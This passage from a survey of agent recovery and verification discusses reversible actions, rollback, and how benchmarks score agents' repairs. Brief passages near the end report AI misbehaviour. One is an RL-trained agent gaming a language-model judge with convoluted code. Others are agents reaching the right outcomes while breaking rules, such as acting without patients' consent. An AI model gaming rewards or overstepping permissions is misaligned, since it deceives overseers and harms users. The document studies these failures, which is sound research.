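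An unannounced change can also make an agent's own notes wrong. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had agents work through series of 16 to 32 tasks in simulated applications, such as a cinema booking system. The agents could save notes on where things are and which rules apply, and use them in later tasks. At 26 points across 18 such series, the environment changed without warning just before a task. Limited budgets kept the agents from re-exploring everything each time.

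Of the 20 models, Gemini 4 Argon was best at updating its notes, but it had recorded only 38% of the required updates after the first affected task. Its task scores averaged 81 out of 100 over the whole series and 50 on the first tasks after a change, though the two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty. Huang and colleagues also followed 487 cases in which the notes had been right before the change. In these cases, the agents had corrected 21% of the outdated content after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. They were much better at preserving valid content, keeping about 90% of it. Some of the delay in correcting notes is excusable because a single task doesn't always reveal everything that has changed.

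These changes happen between tasks, and the agent has to correct its beliefs about the environment rather than a booking it has made. Outdated notes can still prevent it from fixing an earlier action. If the agent has noted where the cab app lists current bookings and the app then moves that list, the agent may look in the old place, find nothing and conclude that there is no cab to cancel.

### Noticing a change and still failing to repair

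An agent that never reads Kaida's reply leaves the calendar entry, the email and the cab as they were. Another agent might read the reply and move the calendar entry but forget the cab. A plain success rate counts both as failures, without distinguishing the agent that missed the change from the one that noticed it but responded incompletely. Better notifications might prevent the first failure but would not prevent the second.

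In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, agents observed all the relevant events in only 14.1% of runs when no unrelated events occurred. Of those runs, 43.1% ended in a correct decision, and in 36.4% the agent described the changes correctly but still decided wrongly. The researchers attribute 79.4% of all failures under changing conditions mainly to poor monitoring. That figure probably understates how much trouble agents have with repair, because each failed run is assigned a single main cause and an agent that misses the change never gets as far as replanning.

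The failures in the coding experiment look different. Tan and colleagues examined runs that failed after the user's edits, on tasks the same model had solved without them. In 63.3% of these runs, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. Claude Opus 4.8 left the conflicting code in place in only 17.2% of its failures, but in 37.9% it replaced the code with something that was also wrong. Models that revised or removed the edit more often tended to lose less performance, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across the nine models.

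Leaving the code in place is arguably not always a failure to repair. The harness presents the edit as the user's own work and can put it back after the agent has removed it. A human programmer whose client restored the same seven lines for the third time might reasonably stop and ask what the client wanted, but the tests count deference to the user as failure. Repetition doesn't explain the whole effect, though, because MiniMax M2.7 lost 12 points whether the harness tried to insert the edit once or three times.

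Repair can be tested without any change during the run. *ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) starts agents in an environment that is already partly wrong, with outdated tasks, duplicates or half-finished work. In one example, the agent is told that something in the setup of a Seattle release "was staged wrong" and is asked to replace the outdated next step. It passes only if it retires the old task, creates the correct one and adds a matching event to the calendar.

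Seven models attempted 362 such tasks, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 45.3%. All seven scored 95% or more on avoiding duplicates. On tasks like the Seattle one, no model passed more than 17.4%, even though the instruction specified what to look for. On another group of tasks, which require the agent to resume interrupted work, success ranged from 17% to 90%. Lai and colleagues attribute this spread largely to whether an agent inspects the existing state before it acts.

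Many of the failures were near misses. On the broader group of tasks that involve repairing state, OpenAI's o3 passed 33.7% but earned 68% of the available partial credit. Some failures may be partly due to unclear instructions, since the Seattle task requires a calendar event but refers to it only as a "sync". But agents often found the outdated item, started on a replacement and stopped before finishing. In the flat-viewing example, this would be like booking a new cab to Flat B at 15:30 without cancelling the 13:30 cab to Flat A.

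## Which actions can be undone, and at what cost

After reading Kaida's reply, an agent still has three stale effects to deal with. It can delete the calendar entry, but it can't take back an email that Kaida has read, and the cab company may charge for a cancellation. How difficult or expensive it is to adapt to a change therefore depends partly on what the agent has already done. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) build a theory on this observation, derive a rule for how far back an agent should go, and test the rule on the StreamBench benchmark.

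### Four classes of action

Zhai and colleagues sort actions by what they do to the environment state:

- An action with no effect is simply a read action.
- A reversible action has an exact inverse. Deleting a new file reverses its creation.
- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but the agent can compensate for it and reach a state that is acceptable under the changed request.
- An irreversible action has no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of data that has no backup.

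Zhai and colleagues call actions with no effect "idempotent", which is confusing because the word normally means something else. Write $\text{exec}(a)$ for the change that action $a$ makes to the state, and $\circ$ for making one change after another. The formula they give is

$$\text{exec}(a) \circ \text{exec}(a) = \text{exec}(a)$$

This is the usual definition of idempotence: doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. That is useful when a call times out, as in UndoBench. But an idempotent action can still have an effect. For example, setting the viewing time to 16:00 satisfies the formula and changes the calendar.

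The actions of the running example fall into three of the four classes:

| Action | Class | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Search the listings or the inbox | No effect | None |
| Enter the viewing in the calendar | Reversible | Delete the entry |
| Email Kaida the details | Compensable | Send her the new details |
| Book the cab | Compensable | Cancel it, perhaps for a fee |

These labels can depend on timing and on what the user changes. The cab booking becomes irreversible once the cab has made the trip. A second message repairs the email if the viewing moves to 16:00, but not if the user decides that the viewing should be a surprise for Kaida.

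### Sagas and reversible actions

Database engineers dealt with irreversible actions long before there were AI agents. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, separated actions that a database can undo from "real" actions, such as dispensing cash, that it can't. A transaction is a group of actions of which either all or none take effect. Gray wrote that once a transaction is complete, only a further, compensating transaction can alter its effects. For example, a company that has underpaid someone makes another payment for the difference.

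*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) applies compensation to long transactions, which delay shorter ones by occupying the database's resources. It proposes splitting a long transaction into a sequence of small ones, called a saga, so that other work can run in between. The database system guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions amend the part that has run. The flat viewing would fit this design well, with each write action paired with its repair. But a saga compensates when a task can't be completed, whereas after Kaida's reply the task can still be completed and much of the work is still useful.

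Other people may also act on an action's effects before anyone compensates for it. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, give the example of a customer who returns a purchase after the shop has already reordered the item from its supplier. Taking the goods back doesn't settle whether the shop should cancel the new order. Korth and colleagues wanted compensation to leave such dependent transactions intact, and they required it to produce a consistent state, but not necessarily the one that would have existed without the purchase.

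Research on automated planning uses a stricter definition, under which an action is reversible if some sequence of actions undoes all its effects. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) studies uniformly reversible actions, for which the same sequence works whatever the state was before. Adding a new calendar entry is uniformly reversible, because deleting it always works. Moving an existing entry to 16:00 isn't, because the agent has to know the old time to restore it. An agent that overwrites an entry without reading it first may therefore be unable to restore it, even though the change is reversible under this definition.

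*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) extends reversibility to actions with costs and uncertain outcomes. In its example, a shopping agent has placed an order and needs to undo it so that the item is back in its cart. Every action costs 1, except returning an item, which costs 10. Before the order ships, the agent can cancel it, search for the item and add it to the cart again, for a total of 3. After the order ships, the agent has to return the item instead of cancelling, which raises the total to 12.

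These costs apply only if everything goes well. The item may become unavailable before the agent has added it to the cart, and then the agent must search again. This could happen any number of times, so no finite budget covers the worst case, even assuming the agent eventually succeeds. Adding an item to the cart in the first place is much safer, because the agent can always undo that at a cost of 1.

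### Exact undoing is rare

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, list three conditions for restoring a state exactly:

1. A complete record of the earlier state exists.
2. The agent, or whoever it acts for, can write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The calendar entry meets all three if the calendar is private. If the entry also sends Kaida an invitation, it fails the third, and deleting it is no longer an exact undo. Waghmare and Sufi put intended messages to outsiders in the most severe of their five classes, even if the sender can delete them, because the recipient may already know the contents. Zhai and colleagues would count the same message as compensable, because they consider whether the user can accept the new state, whereas Waghmare and Sufi consider whether the old one can be restored.

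Few real tools offer an exact undo. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol. They labelled 333 as read-only. Of the other 203, they labelled 31 as exactly restorable and put 115 in the most severe class. One of the two researchers then reviewed 150 tools, including all 31 labelled restorable, and rated 148 of them, only 2 as exactly restorable. The ratings matched the original labels for 75 tools and were more severe for 67. The review wasn't independent, since the reviewer mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed, but it shows how much a label depends on the assumptions behind it. Some of the disagreements were about whether outsiders would see a change and who could reverse it.

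Restoring something exactly as it was can be the wrong repair if someone else has changed it since. In experiments with text files, Waghmare and Sufi had someone else edit a file after the agent. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text as intended, but erased the other person's work. Merging the versions kept later edits when they were in a separate paragraph and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. In the flat-viewing example, the user might add the landlord's phone number to the calendar entry after the agent has created it. If the agent then deletes the entry to make a new one for Flat B, the number is lost.

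Software for agents rarely provides a way to undo actions. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) covers 435 works on persistent agents, and 27 of them offer any way to roll back. A general undo button could also mislead users about what it restores, so *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, includes a preview that marks the effects the software can't automatically compensate for.

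### The cost of adapting to a change

Suppose a change arrives after $n$ steps. In the framework of Zhai and colleagues, the agent chooses a step $k$ to return to, repairs the effects of the later steps, and continues from there with the updated request. The adaptation cost is

$$\text{AdaptCost} = C_{\text{comp}} + C_{\text{waste}}$$

where $C_{\text{comp}}$ is the cost of the repairs and $C_{\text{waste}}$ is the cost of the steps the agent discards. Returning to step $k$ means something different for the agent's context and for the environment. The harness can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it can't do the same to Kaida's inbox.

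Zhai and colleagues then argue that every algorithm faces some unavoidable costs, summarising the argument as "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". If an action conflicts with the new request, the repair depends on the action's class. An action with no effect needs no repair, and a reversible action needs only its inverse, usually at low cost. A compensable action has a compensation cost that no agent can avoid once the action has taken place. If the action is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new request.

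The proof is short because each case follows from the definition of its class. The last case is slightly too strong, since the definition of an irreversible action also covers actions that can be compensated for but where doing so is prohibitively expensive. The claim is useful mainly as a warning that some improvements have to come from the services an agent uses, such as a cab company offering free cancellation, because even a better model can't unsend an email.

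Planning can still reduce these costs, because they are unavoidable only after the agent has acted, and a planner can decide when to act. An agent that waits for Kaida's answer before booking the cab pays no cancellation fee. Zhai and colleagues deny that a better planner could reduce the costs. They do recommend postponing irreversible steps, but they present this as a change to the tools or the workflow, even though postponing a step is planning when the agent chooses the order of its own actions.

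Zhai and colleagues also propose the reversibility ratio $\rho(T)$ as a measure of how hard a task will be to adapt. It is the share of the tools available for task $T$ that are reversible or have no effect. They say that a run of $n$ steps contains on average at least $(1-\rho(T))\,n$ actions with unavoidable costs.

This doesn't follow, because the ratio is based on the tools an agent could use, not the actions it takes. If half of the available tools are costly to undo, an agent that sends one email and books one cab has taken two costly actions whether its run lasts 10 steps or 100, yet the supposed minimum rises from 5 to 50. The minimum would hold if the agent picked its tools at random and every costly action conflicted with the change. In one of the runs that Zhai and colleagues describe in detail, the ratio was 0.25 and there were nine steps before the change, which gives a minimum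 of 6.75 costly actions, but the agent had taken only one.

### Rolling back to the earliest conflict

How far back should the agent go? The rule that Zhai and colleagues propose, earliest-conflict rollback, has three steps:

1. Go through the run from the beginning and find the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the updated request. A language model judges whether each such action conflicts.
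2. Reverse or compensate that action and every later one. If one of them is irreversible, use a fallback.
3. Cut the context back to just before the conflict and make a new plan.

In this example, a run of the flat viewing has ten steps, and the user has also asked for a reminder to bring identification. Each discarded step counts as a cost of 1, and the repair costs are invented for illustration.

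| Step | Action | Class | Cost of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up Kaida's address | No effect | 0 |
| 2 | Read the listing for Flat A | No effect | 0 |
| 3 | Check the calendar for 14:00 | No effect | 0 |
| 4 | Enter the viewing of Flat A | Reversible | 1 |
| 5 | Email Kaida the details | Compensable | 2 |
| 6 | Look up the travel time | No effect | 0 |
| 7 | Compare cab prices | No effect | 0 |
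| 8 | Book the cab for 13:30 | Compensable | 5 |
| 9 | Check which documents to bring | No effect | 0 |
| 10 | Put "bring identification" on the to-do list | Reversible | 1 |

Kaida now asks for Flat B at 16:00. Suppose the model judges that the earlier email to her needs no correction, since she has already answered it and the agent will write to confirm the new plan anyway. The earliest conflict is then the cab in step 8, so the agent returns to the end of step 7. It discards three steps, cancels the cab and deletes the reminder, for a total of $3 + 5 + 1 = 9$. A full restart discards all ten steps and repairs all four write actions, for a total of $10 + 9 = 19$.

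Why not return to some point in between? Going back to the end of step 4 would cost $6 + 8 = 14$, because the agent would discard three more steps and also have to compensate for the email. This is the idea of the proof. The agent can't keep the conflicting action, so it has to return to some point before it. Every step further back can only add repairs and discarded work, so the latest point before the conflict must be the cheapest. (Zhai and colleagues claim that it is the only cheapest point, but their assumptions allow ties.)

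The proof assumes that only compensable and irreversible actions can conflict with the new request. The example violates this assumption. Step 4 put a viewing of Flat A in the calendar, and that entry is now wrong, but the agent never checks it because the action is reversible. After the rollback, the user still has a viewing of Flat A at 14:00. If the model had flagged the email instead, the agent would have gone back to the end of step 4, and the wrong entry would still be there.

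The agent may remove the entry when it makes its new plan, because step 4 is still in its context. But that repair would depend on the model's judgement, not on the rule. Steps 6 and 7 also remain in the context, with a travel time and cab prices for the wrong flat. As the tests of changed requests showed, outdated information can mislead an agent even when it also has the current request. A simple fix would be to check reversible actions for conflicts too, but the agent in the example would then have to return to the end of step 3 and discard even more.

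The rule can also undo too much. The reminder in step 10 is just as useful for Flat B, but the agent deletes it because it comes after the cab booking, and then has to add it again. If the agent instead only deleted the calendar entry and cancelled the cab, the repairs would cost $1 + 5 = 6$ and the two lost steps 2, for a total of 8. The rule's rollback costs 9 and leaves the calendar entry in place, and fixing that too would bring its total to 11. The proof doesn't consider such selective repairs, since it compares only rollbacks that undo everything from some point onward. Selective repair is closer to what Korth and colleagues wanted from compensation, though it requires the agent to work out which later actions depend on the stale ones.

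A smaller problem is that the published algorithm repairs actions in the order the agent took them, although actions usually have to be undone in reverse order. For example, an agent that has created a folder and then put a file in it should remove the file before the folder.

### Results on StreamBench

StreamBench (unrelated to the 2024 *StreamBench*, a benchmark of how agents improve with feedback) has three scenarios: planning an event, arranging a trip, and writing and publishing a report. Each takes 12 to 15 steps. The tools are simulated, and each is labeled with its class. Zhai and colleagues varied the reversibility ratio from 1 to 0.25 by enabling different tools. Immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action, the request changes in a way that contradicts that action. For example, the user asks for an outdoor barbecue just after the agent has sent out a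 proposal for an indoor dinner.

The main experiment has 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, 144 for each of seven policies. Under the five main policies, the agent knows about the change from the start, follows the rollback rule, restarts completely, carries on with the new request without undoing anything, or ignores the change. Knowing in advance is impossible in practice and serves as an upper reference point. A separate instance of a DeepSeek model scored each run from 1 to 5 after reading the agent's final statement and the contents of its emails, bookings and payments.

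| Policy | Overall quality | Discarded actions | Addition | Restriction | Replacement | Cancellation | Reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know in advance | 3.79 | 0 | 3.94 | 3.33 | 3.68 | 4.94 | 3.50 |
| Full restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.34 | 2.93 | 3.08 | 3.46 | 3.22 |
| Rollback rule | 3.07 | 0.78 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 2.93 | 2.94 | 3.11 |
| Carry on | 2.78 | 0 | 3.63 | 1.92 | 2.72 | 2.80 | 2.93 |
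| Ignore | 1.99 | 0 | 3.19 | 1.69 | 1.50 | 2.06 | 1.07 |

The last five columns give the quality for each type of change. With the rollback rule, the agent does about as well as with a full restart and discards far fewer actions. On a slightly larger set of runs, the full restart scored 0.11 points higher in quality than the rule, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 points lower to 0.27 points higher.

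The rule discards few actions largely because of when the change arrives. If the change always comes right after the first costly action and contradicts it, the rule has only one action to discard. Zhai and colleagues also varied the timing, using a deterministic program in place of the language model. When the change came right after the first costly action, a full restart discarded 11 times as many actions as the rule (5.33 against 0.49). When it came after all the costly actions, a full restart discarded less than 4 times as many (7.67 against 2.10). The count for full restarts is also hard to interpret, because Zhai and colleagues define wasted actions as those from before the change but report 17 of them in the run with nine steps before the change.

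Runs with the rollback rule discarded less work than full restarts but used more tokens, about 137,000 on average, including those for judging the result, compared with 117,000. The rule's benefit is that it leaves more of the environment unchanged, with 0.78 repairs per run compared with 3.44 for full restarts.

Finding out about a change late lowers scores most when the change is a cancellation. An agent that knows from the start that the user doesn't want something scores 4.94, while one that finds out later and applies the rule scores 2.94. For the other types of change, the gap is between 0.34 and 0.75 points. These scores seem to contradict Zhai and colleagues' claim that cancellation is the easiest type for all policies because the agent only has to send a notice. An agent that knows in advance never sends the unwanted message, but the others have to send it and then take it back,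 which probably looks inconsistent to the judge. Some of the gap must therefore be unavoidable. But a full restart scores 3.46 on the same cancellations, so an agent that applies the rule probably loses some quality it could have kept.

Rollback helps most when the user adds a restriction, such as a lower budget. In that case it scores 0.80 points higher than carrying on, compared with at most 0.21 points higher for any other type of change. When the user only adds something, carrying on is just as good.

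The results by reversibility ratio don't support the theory well. If changes are harder to handle because actions can't easily be undone, rollback should matter most when many tools are hard to undo. But carrying on scored slightly higher than the rule at a ratio of 0.5 (2.96 against 2.84) and the same at 0.25 (2.92). Zhai and colleagues write that the rule gets closer to advance knowledge as the ratio rises, and that the gap shrinks from 0.87 points at 0.25 to 0.19 at 1. But their table puts the gap at 0.44 for a ratio of 0.25 and at 0.77 for a ratio of 0.75. The breakdown also doesn't fit the overall scores. Carrying on scored 2.78 overall, which is also its lowest score at any ratio, and that can't happen if the runs are spread evenly over the four ratios.

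Some of the variation in quality scores seems unrelated to the rule. One of the two remaining policies rolls back to the first compensable action whether or not it conflicts with the change. Because StreamBench's change is designed to contradict that action, this policy and the rule should usually return to the same point. They discard almost the same number of actions (0.74 and 0.78), yet their quality scores differ by 0.17 points, more than half of the rule's 0.29-point advantage over carrying on. The other policy, which returns to saved checkpoints, scored 2.96 and discarded 3.35 actions.

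The quality advantage is also weaker on the other models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the rule scored 2.07, carrying on 1.88, ignoring the change 2.08 and a full restart 2.48. With GPT-4o-mini, the rule was only 0.03 points better than carrying on. Zhai and colleagues think that rollback helps only if the agent can make a coherent new plan afterwards. Today's strongest models are much better at planning than any of these three, so they might gain more from rollback, but they might also repair more without being told to.

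These scores are limited evidence because the judge belongs to the same model family as the main agent, and averaging its three scores per run doesn't remove any bias they share. The labels on the simulated tools also simplify the problem. Outside the benchmark, an agent would first have to find out which of its actions it can undo, and the review by Waghmare and Sufi suggests that even people who study this question can't settle it easily.

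### Checking reversibility before acting

A harness could check how reversible an action is before the agent takes it, while any losses can still be avoided. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check. For each write action, a program looks for a sequence of tool calls that would undo it, using relations between tools that people have written down in advance. The program scores each call in the sequence from 0 to 1, with lower scores for repairs that involve a loss such as a fee. The harness blocks the action if the lowest score is below 0.8 or if the program finds no way to undo the action.

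Kang and colleagues tested the check with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. In the airline tasks, four of the weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest scored lower. In the shop tasks, five of the six models scored lower. In these tasks, the harness most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers can legitimately ask for.

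Much of the gain on the airline tasks may have come from doing less. When Kang and colleagues removed every relation that allowed an airline action to pass, so that the harness blocked nearly every write action, one of the weaker models gained 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 with the full set of relations.

When there is no acceptable limit on the cost of reversing an action, Canonaco and colleagues suggest asking a person instead of blocking the action. In the flat-viewing example, the agent could enter the appointment in the calendar on its own but ask the user before booking a cab that it can't cancel for free.

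## Comparing the result with annotated ground truth

After Kaida's reply, an agent may make a mistake, such as entering the new viewing at the wrong hour, and then correct it so that everything ends up as it should be. Whether the agent passes the test depends on what the verifier compares with the ground truth. A final-state check compares only the environment state after the run. Write-action matching pairs each of the agent's write actions with an annotated one, so the mistake counts too.

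### Final-state checks

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses a final-state check for simulated customer service at an online shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent reads and changes a database through its tools. Annotators write down the correct write actions for each task. The target for the check is the state that these actions produce, as *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes. The reward for a run is

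$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where both factors are 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the target. The second is 1 if the agent's replies contain the information the customer needs, such as the two refund amounts in a task about returning a water bottle.

This comparison only works if each task has a single correct final database. If the simulated customer's instructions don't mention a payment method, the customer may choose a different one in each run, and the correct database changes with it. To remove such ambiguities, Yao and colleagues repeatedly ran an agent on each task, read what happened and rewrote the instructions. They ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected the tasks where the agent rarely or never succeeded.

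τ-bench's scoring rule lets the agent take any route to the target. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) criticises τ-bench for requiring a single predetermined sequence of actions and leaving no room to correct errors. The scoring rule does neither, but the shop's policy often has the same effect. A customer can change or cancel a pending order only once and return or exchange a delivered order only once, so an agent that exchanges the wrong item can't correct the mistake even if it notices immediately.

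Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a similar check for 507 business tasks. In its main example, a user asks for a quiet hotel room, and the agent must add the request to the booking. The verifier computes a hash (a short fingerprint of the data) of the final records and compares it with the hash of the expected records. A language model judges only narrow questions of wording, such as whether the reply says that the room is subject to availability. Microsoft advises against testing the order of tool calls, because a good agent might read the support ticket first or retry a failed lookup.

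A hash shows whether the records are right, but not what went wrong. To find out, Microsoft examined the logs of failed runs by 12 models. On average, 77.5% of the failures involved a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup that the agent didn't recover from. In another 12.1%, the agent made a wrong change, and in 2.5% it never attempted the change. The reply to the user caused the remaining 7.9%.

Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the probability that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed. For bookings and emails, it is a better measure than pass@k, which requires only one success. The two can differ widely. When Microsoft gave each model 20 attempts per task, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65% of all attempts. It completed 91% of the tasks at least once, but only 25% in all 20 attempts.

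### State differences

Instead of comparing two complete databases, a verifier can look at what the agent changed. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, built copies of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar, and save all their tables before and after a run. If $T_{\text{before}}$ and $T_{\text{after}}$ are the rows of a table at those two times, then

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} = T_{\text{after}} \setminus T_{\text{before}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{del}} = T_{\text{before}} \setminus T_{\text{after}}$$

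A third set contains the rows that changed but kept their identifier. The ground truth is a list of assertions about these differences. For the flat viewing, one assertion might require exactly one added calendar row with "Flat B" in the title and a start time of 16:00. An assertion can match just part of a text, so the agent doesn't have to reproduce the annotator's wording.

Every change must either satisfy an assertion or affect only fields that the verifier ignores, such as the time of the last update. Any other change is an unwanted side effect and reduces the task's score to zero. An agent that satisfies 8 of 10 assertions gets 8 points, or 0 if it also deletes an unrelated file.

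Pysklo and colleagues write that τ-bench doesn't check whether an agent has modified unrelated data, but this seems to conflict with τ-bench's requirement that the whole database be identical to the target. Working with differences has clearer advantages in identifying the wrong record and allowing partial credit.

The result of a recovery test can depend on when the tester takes the first snapshot. Suppose the agent forgets to cancel the 13:30 cab. If the tester takes the snapshot before the agent's first action, the old booking shows up as an added row not covered by any assertion, and the agent scores zero. If the tester takes it just before Kaida's reply, the booking is in both snapshots, so the comparison misses the error. The tester then needs a separate assertion that the agent cancelled the old cab.

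### Milestones and minefields

Lu, Holleis and colleagues score the run as well as its result. In ToolSandbox, milestones are events that must happen, and some of them must happen before others. If a user wants to send a text message while the phone has no cellular service, the agent has to switch the service on before sending the message, but it can look up the contact at any point before that. The verifier finds the assignment of milestones to moments in the run that fits best while respecting this order, and averages how closely each one matches. Minefields are events that must not happen, and a single one sets the score to zero:

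$$\text{score} = \text{score}_{M+} \times \mathbb{I}(\text{score}_{M-} = 0)$$

Here $\text{score}_{M+}$ and $\text{score}_{M-}$ are the scores for matching the milestones and the minefields, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An error that the agent corrects doesn't lower the final score unless the designer has declared it a minefield, in which case correcting it doesn't restore the score, so the designer has to anticipate which errors will matter.

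### How the ARE Verifier matches write actions

Gaia2, the benchmark from which the flat viewing comes, uses write-action matching. Its program, the ARE Verifier, ignores read actions, so an agent can search as much as it likes. If we assume that the calendar has no tool for editing entries, the ground truth after Kaida's reply could consist of six write actions:

- deleting the entry for Flat A
- adding an entry for Flat B at 16:00
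- emailing Kaida to confirm
- cancelling the 13:30 cab
- booking a cab to Flat B for 15:30
- reporting to the user, which counts because the agent does it through a tool

Froger and colleagues describe how the verifier compares such a list with what the agent did:

1. It counts how often the agent used each write tool. If any count differs from the ground truth, the agent fails.
2. It sorts the annotated actions so that each comes after the ones it depends on. In the example, the report to the user comes last, and the other five are independent of each other.
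3. It takes each annotated action in turn and looks for an action by the agent that used the same tool and that it hasn't already matched.
4. It compares the arguments of the two actions. Some must be exactly equal, such as the identifier of the email to which the agent is replying. For free text, a language model judges whether the two versions are equivalent, with the user's task as context and guidelines for each tool.
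5. It checks causality. Every annotated action on which this one depends must already have a match, and the agent must have performed the matching action earlier.
6. Where the ground truth specifies a delay, it also checks the timing.

The agent passes if every annotated action has a match. Independent actions can come in any order, so booking the new cab before writing to Kaida is fine.

### How accurate the verifier is

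Froger and colleagues first tested the ARE Verifier on altered copies of the ground truth, knowing whether each alteration should change the verdict. Because such tests only catch errors that someone has thought of, the researchers also labelled 450 real runs by hand and compared the verifier with a language model that received all the agent's actions and all the criteria in one prompt. Both used Llama 3.3 70B.

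| Verifier | Agreement | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARE Verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Language model alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Agreement is the share of verdicts that match the labels. Precision is the share of passed runs that deserved to pass, and recall is the share of runs that deserved to pass and did. The figures imply that about a third of the runs deserved to pass. The language model alone must have passed roughly 100 runs that it should have failed, while the ARE Verifier passed one or two. Both used the same model, so the improvement comes from giving it small questions and leaving the rest to ordinary code. A stronger model would probably do better on its own than Llama 3.3 did.

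The labels record which verdict the verifier was supposed to return. High agreement therefore shows that the verifier applies its rules correctly, but not that the rules are right. If the rules wrongly fail an agent for correcting its own mistake, the label is also a fail, so the verifier's verdict matches it.

An agent can also learn to exploit a verifier. Froger and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning, using the verifier's verdict as the reward. In search tasks, the agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated code. The language model judge accepted one answer that was supposed to name the contact with the most calendar events but consisted largely of nested "if" statements and named nobody. Search tasks are especially vulnerable because the answer is the only write action, so the counts and the causality check can rule out very little and the verdict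 depends on the judge. Froger and colleagues fixed the problem by having the judge also check the style of the text in every task, and they observed no further hacking in later experiments.

### Three runs of the flat viewing

Consider three ways in which an agent might respond to Kaida's reply:

| Run | What the agent does | Final-state check | Write-action matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at once | Performs the six annotated write actions | Pass | Pass |
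| Corrected error | Enters Flat B at 15:00, deletes the entry and enters it again at 16:00; otherwise correct | Pass | Fail, because of one extra addition and one extra deletion |
| Stale cab | Does everything except cancel the 13:30 cab | Fail | Fail, because the cancellation is missing |

The methods disagree only about the run in which the agent corrects an error. The calendar ends up exactly as the user wants it, but the agent has added two entries and deleted two, while the ground truth has one addition and one deletion. Because of this mismatch, the ARE Verifier rejects the run at the first step, before it compares any times or texts.

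A final-state check isn't always this lenient. The second entry for Flat B may have a different identifier from the one in the target, so the tester has to exclude such fields from the comparison. If the agent had instead booked and cancelled the wrong cab, the cab company's database might keep the booking and mark it as cancelled. The agent would then fail a test that requires identical databases, because the target has no such record. Whether a corrected error counts against the agent can therefore depend on how a service stores cancellations.

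### Whether a corrected error should count as a failure

Froger and colleagues defend the stricter verdict. They note that their method can distinguish an agent that adds an event in the wrong place and then corrects it from one that is right the first time, and they cite safety as a reason to do so. Their concern is reasonable, because an agent that needs two attempts at a calendar entry may also need two at a payment, which it can't always reverse. Calendar entries are therefore a low-risk way to measure how careful an agent is.

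But in a test of recovery, this verdict doesn't measure recovery, because an agent that notices its mistake and fixes it fails just like one that leaves the viewing scheduled for 15:00. The effect on training could be worse. Froger and colleagues intend their verifier to provide a reward for reinforcement learning, and an agent that has made a wrong write action can no longer earn that reward, so it has no incentive to fix the mistake.

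If only a single verdict is possible and the calendar is private, passing the corrected run seems right. The user gets what she asked for, and nobody acted on the wrong entry in the few seconds it existed. But if each new entry sends Kaida an invitation, she has received one for the wrong hour and may have rearranged her afternoon. The final calendar and the agent's write actions are the same in both cases, so checking the calendar passes both and matching write actions fails both, regardless of who saw the error.

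### Harm that the final state doesn't show

*IS-Bench*, by Lu, Chen and colleagues, tested models that control a simulated household robot. A robot asked to put an apple on a plate might put it on a dirty plate and wipe the plate afterwards. It would pass a check of the final state because the apple ends up on a clean plate, even though the apple has touched the dirt.

Lu, Chen and colleagues therefore link each safety condition to a risky step. Some conditions must hold before the step. For example, the plate must be clean before the apple goes on it. Others must be met afterwards, such as turning off the stove after using it. About a quarter of the 388 risks in their 161 scenarios are of the "before" type. This distinction is useful for recovery because a later action can satisfy an "after" condition but can't make up for breaking a "before" condition. In the flat viewing, the agent should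 check that the user is free at 16:00 before confirming that time with Kaida, and cancel the old cab after the viewing moves.

Messages raise a similar problem. Suppose the agent emails Kaida the wrong hour and then sends a correction. If the final-state check includes sent mail, the wrong email counts as an error whether or not the correction follows, and a strict check treats the correction as another unexpected message. If the check leaves out sent mail, the agent passes even if it never corrects the hour. If the email tool can delete messages from both mailboxes, deleting the email makes the final state look correct even though Kaida may have read it.

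An agent can also reach the right state by breaking rules. Yao and colleagues call their reward necessary but not sufficient, since an agent could return an item without the customer's confirmation and still score 1. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success". It seems to be common. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect reward on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found at least one procedural violation in 48. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents act on behalf of patients, 921 of 1,974 runs reached every required outcome, but 254 of those broke a rule. Most often, the agent lacked permission, usually the patient's consent. Even Claude Opus 5, which reached the outcomes most often (in 81.6% of its runs), broke a rule in 36% of those successful runs.

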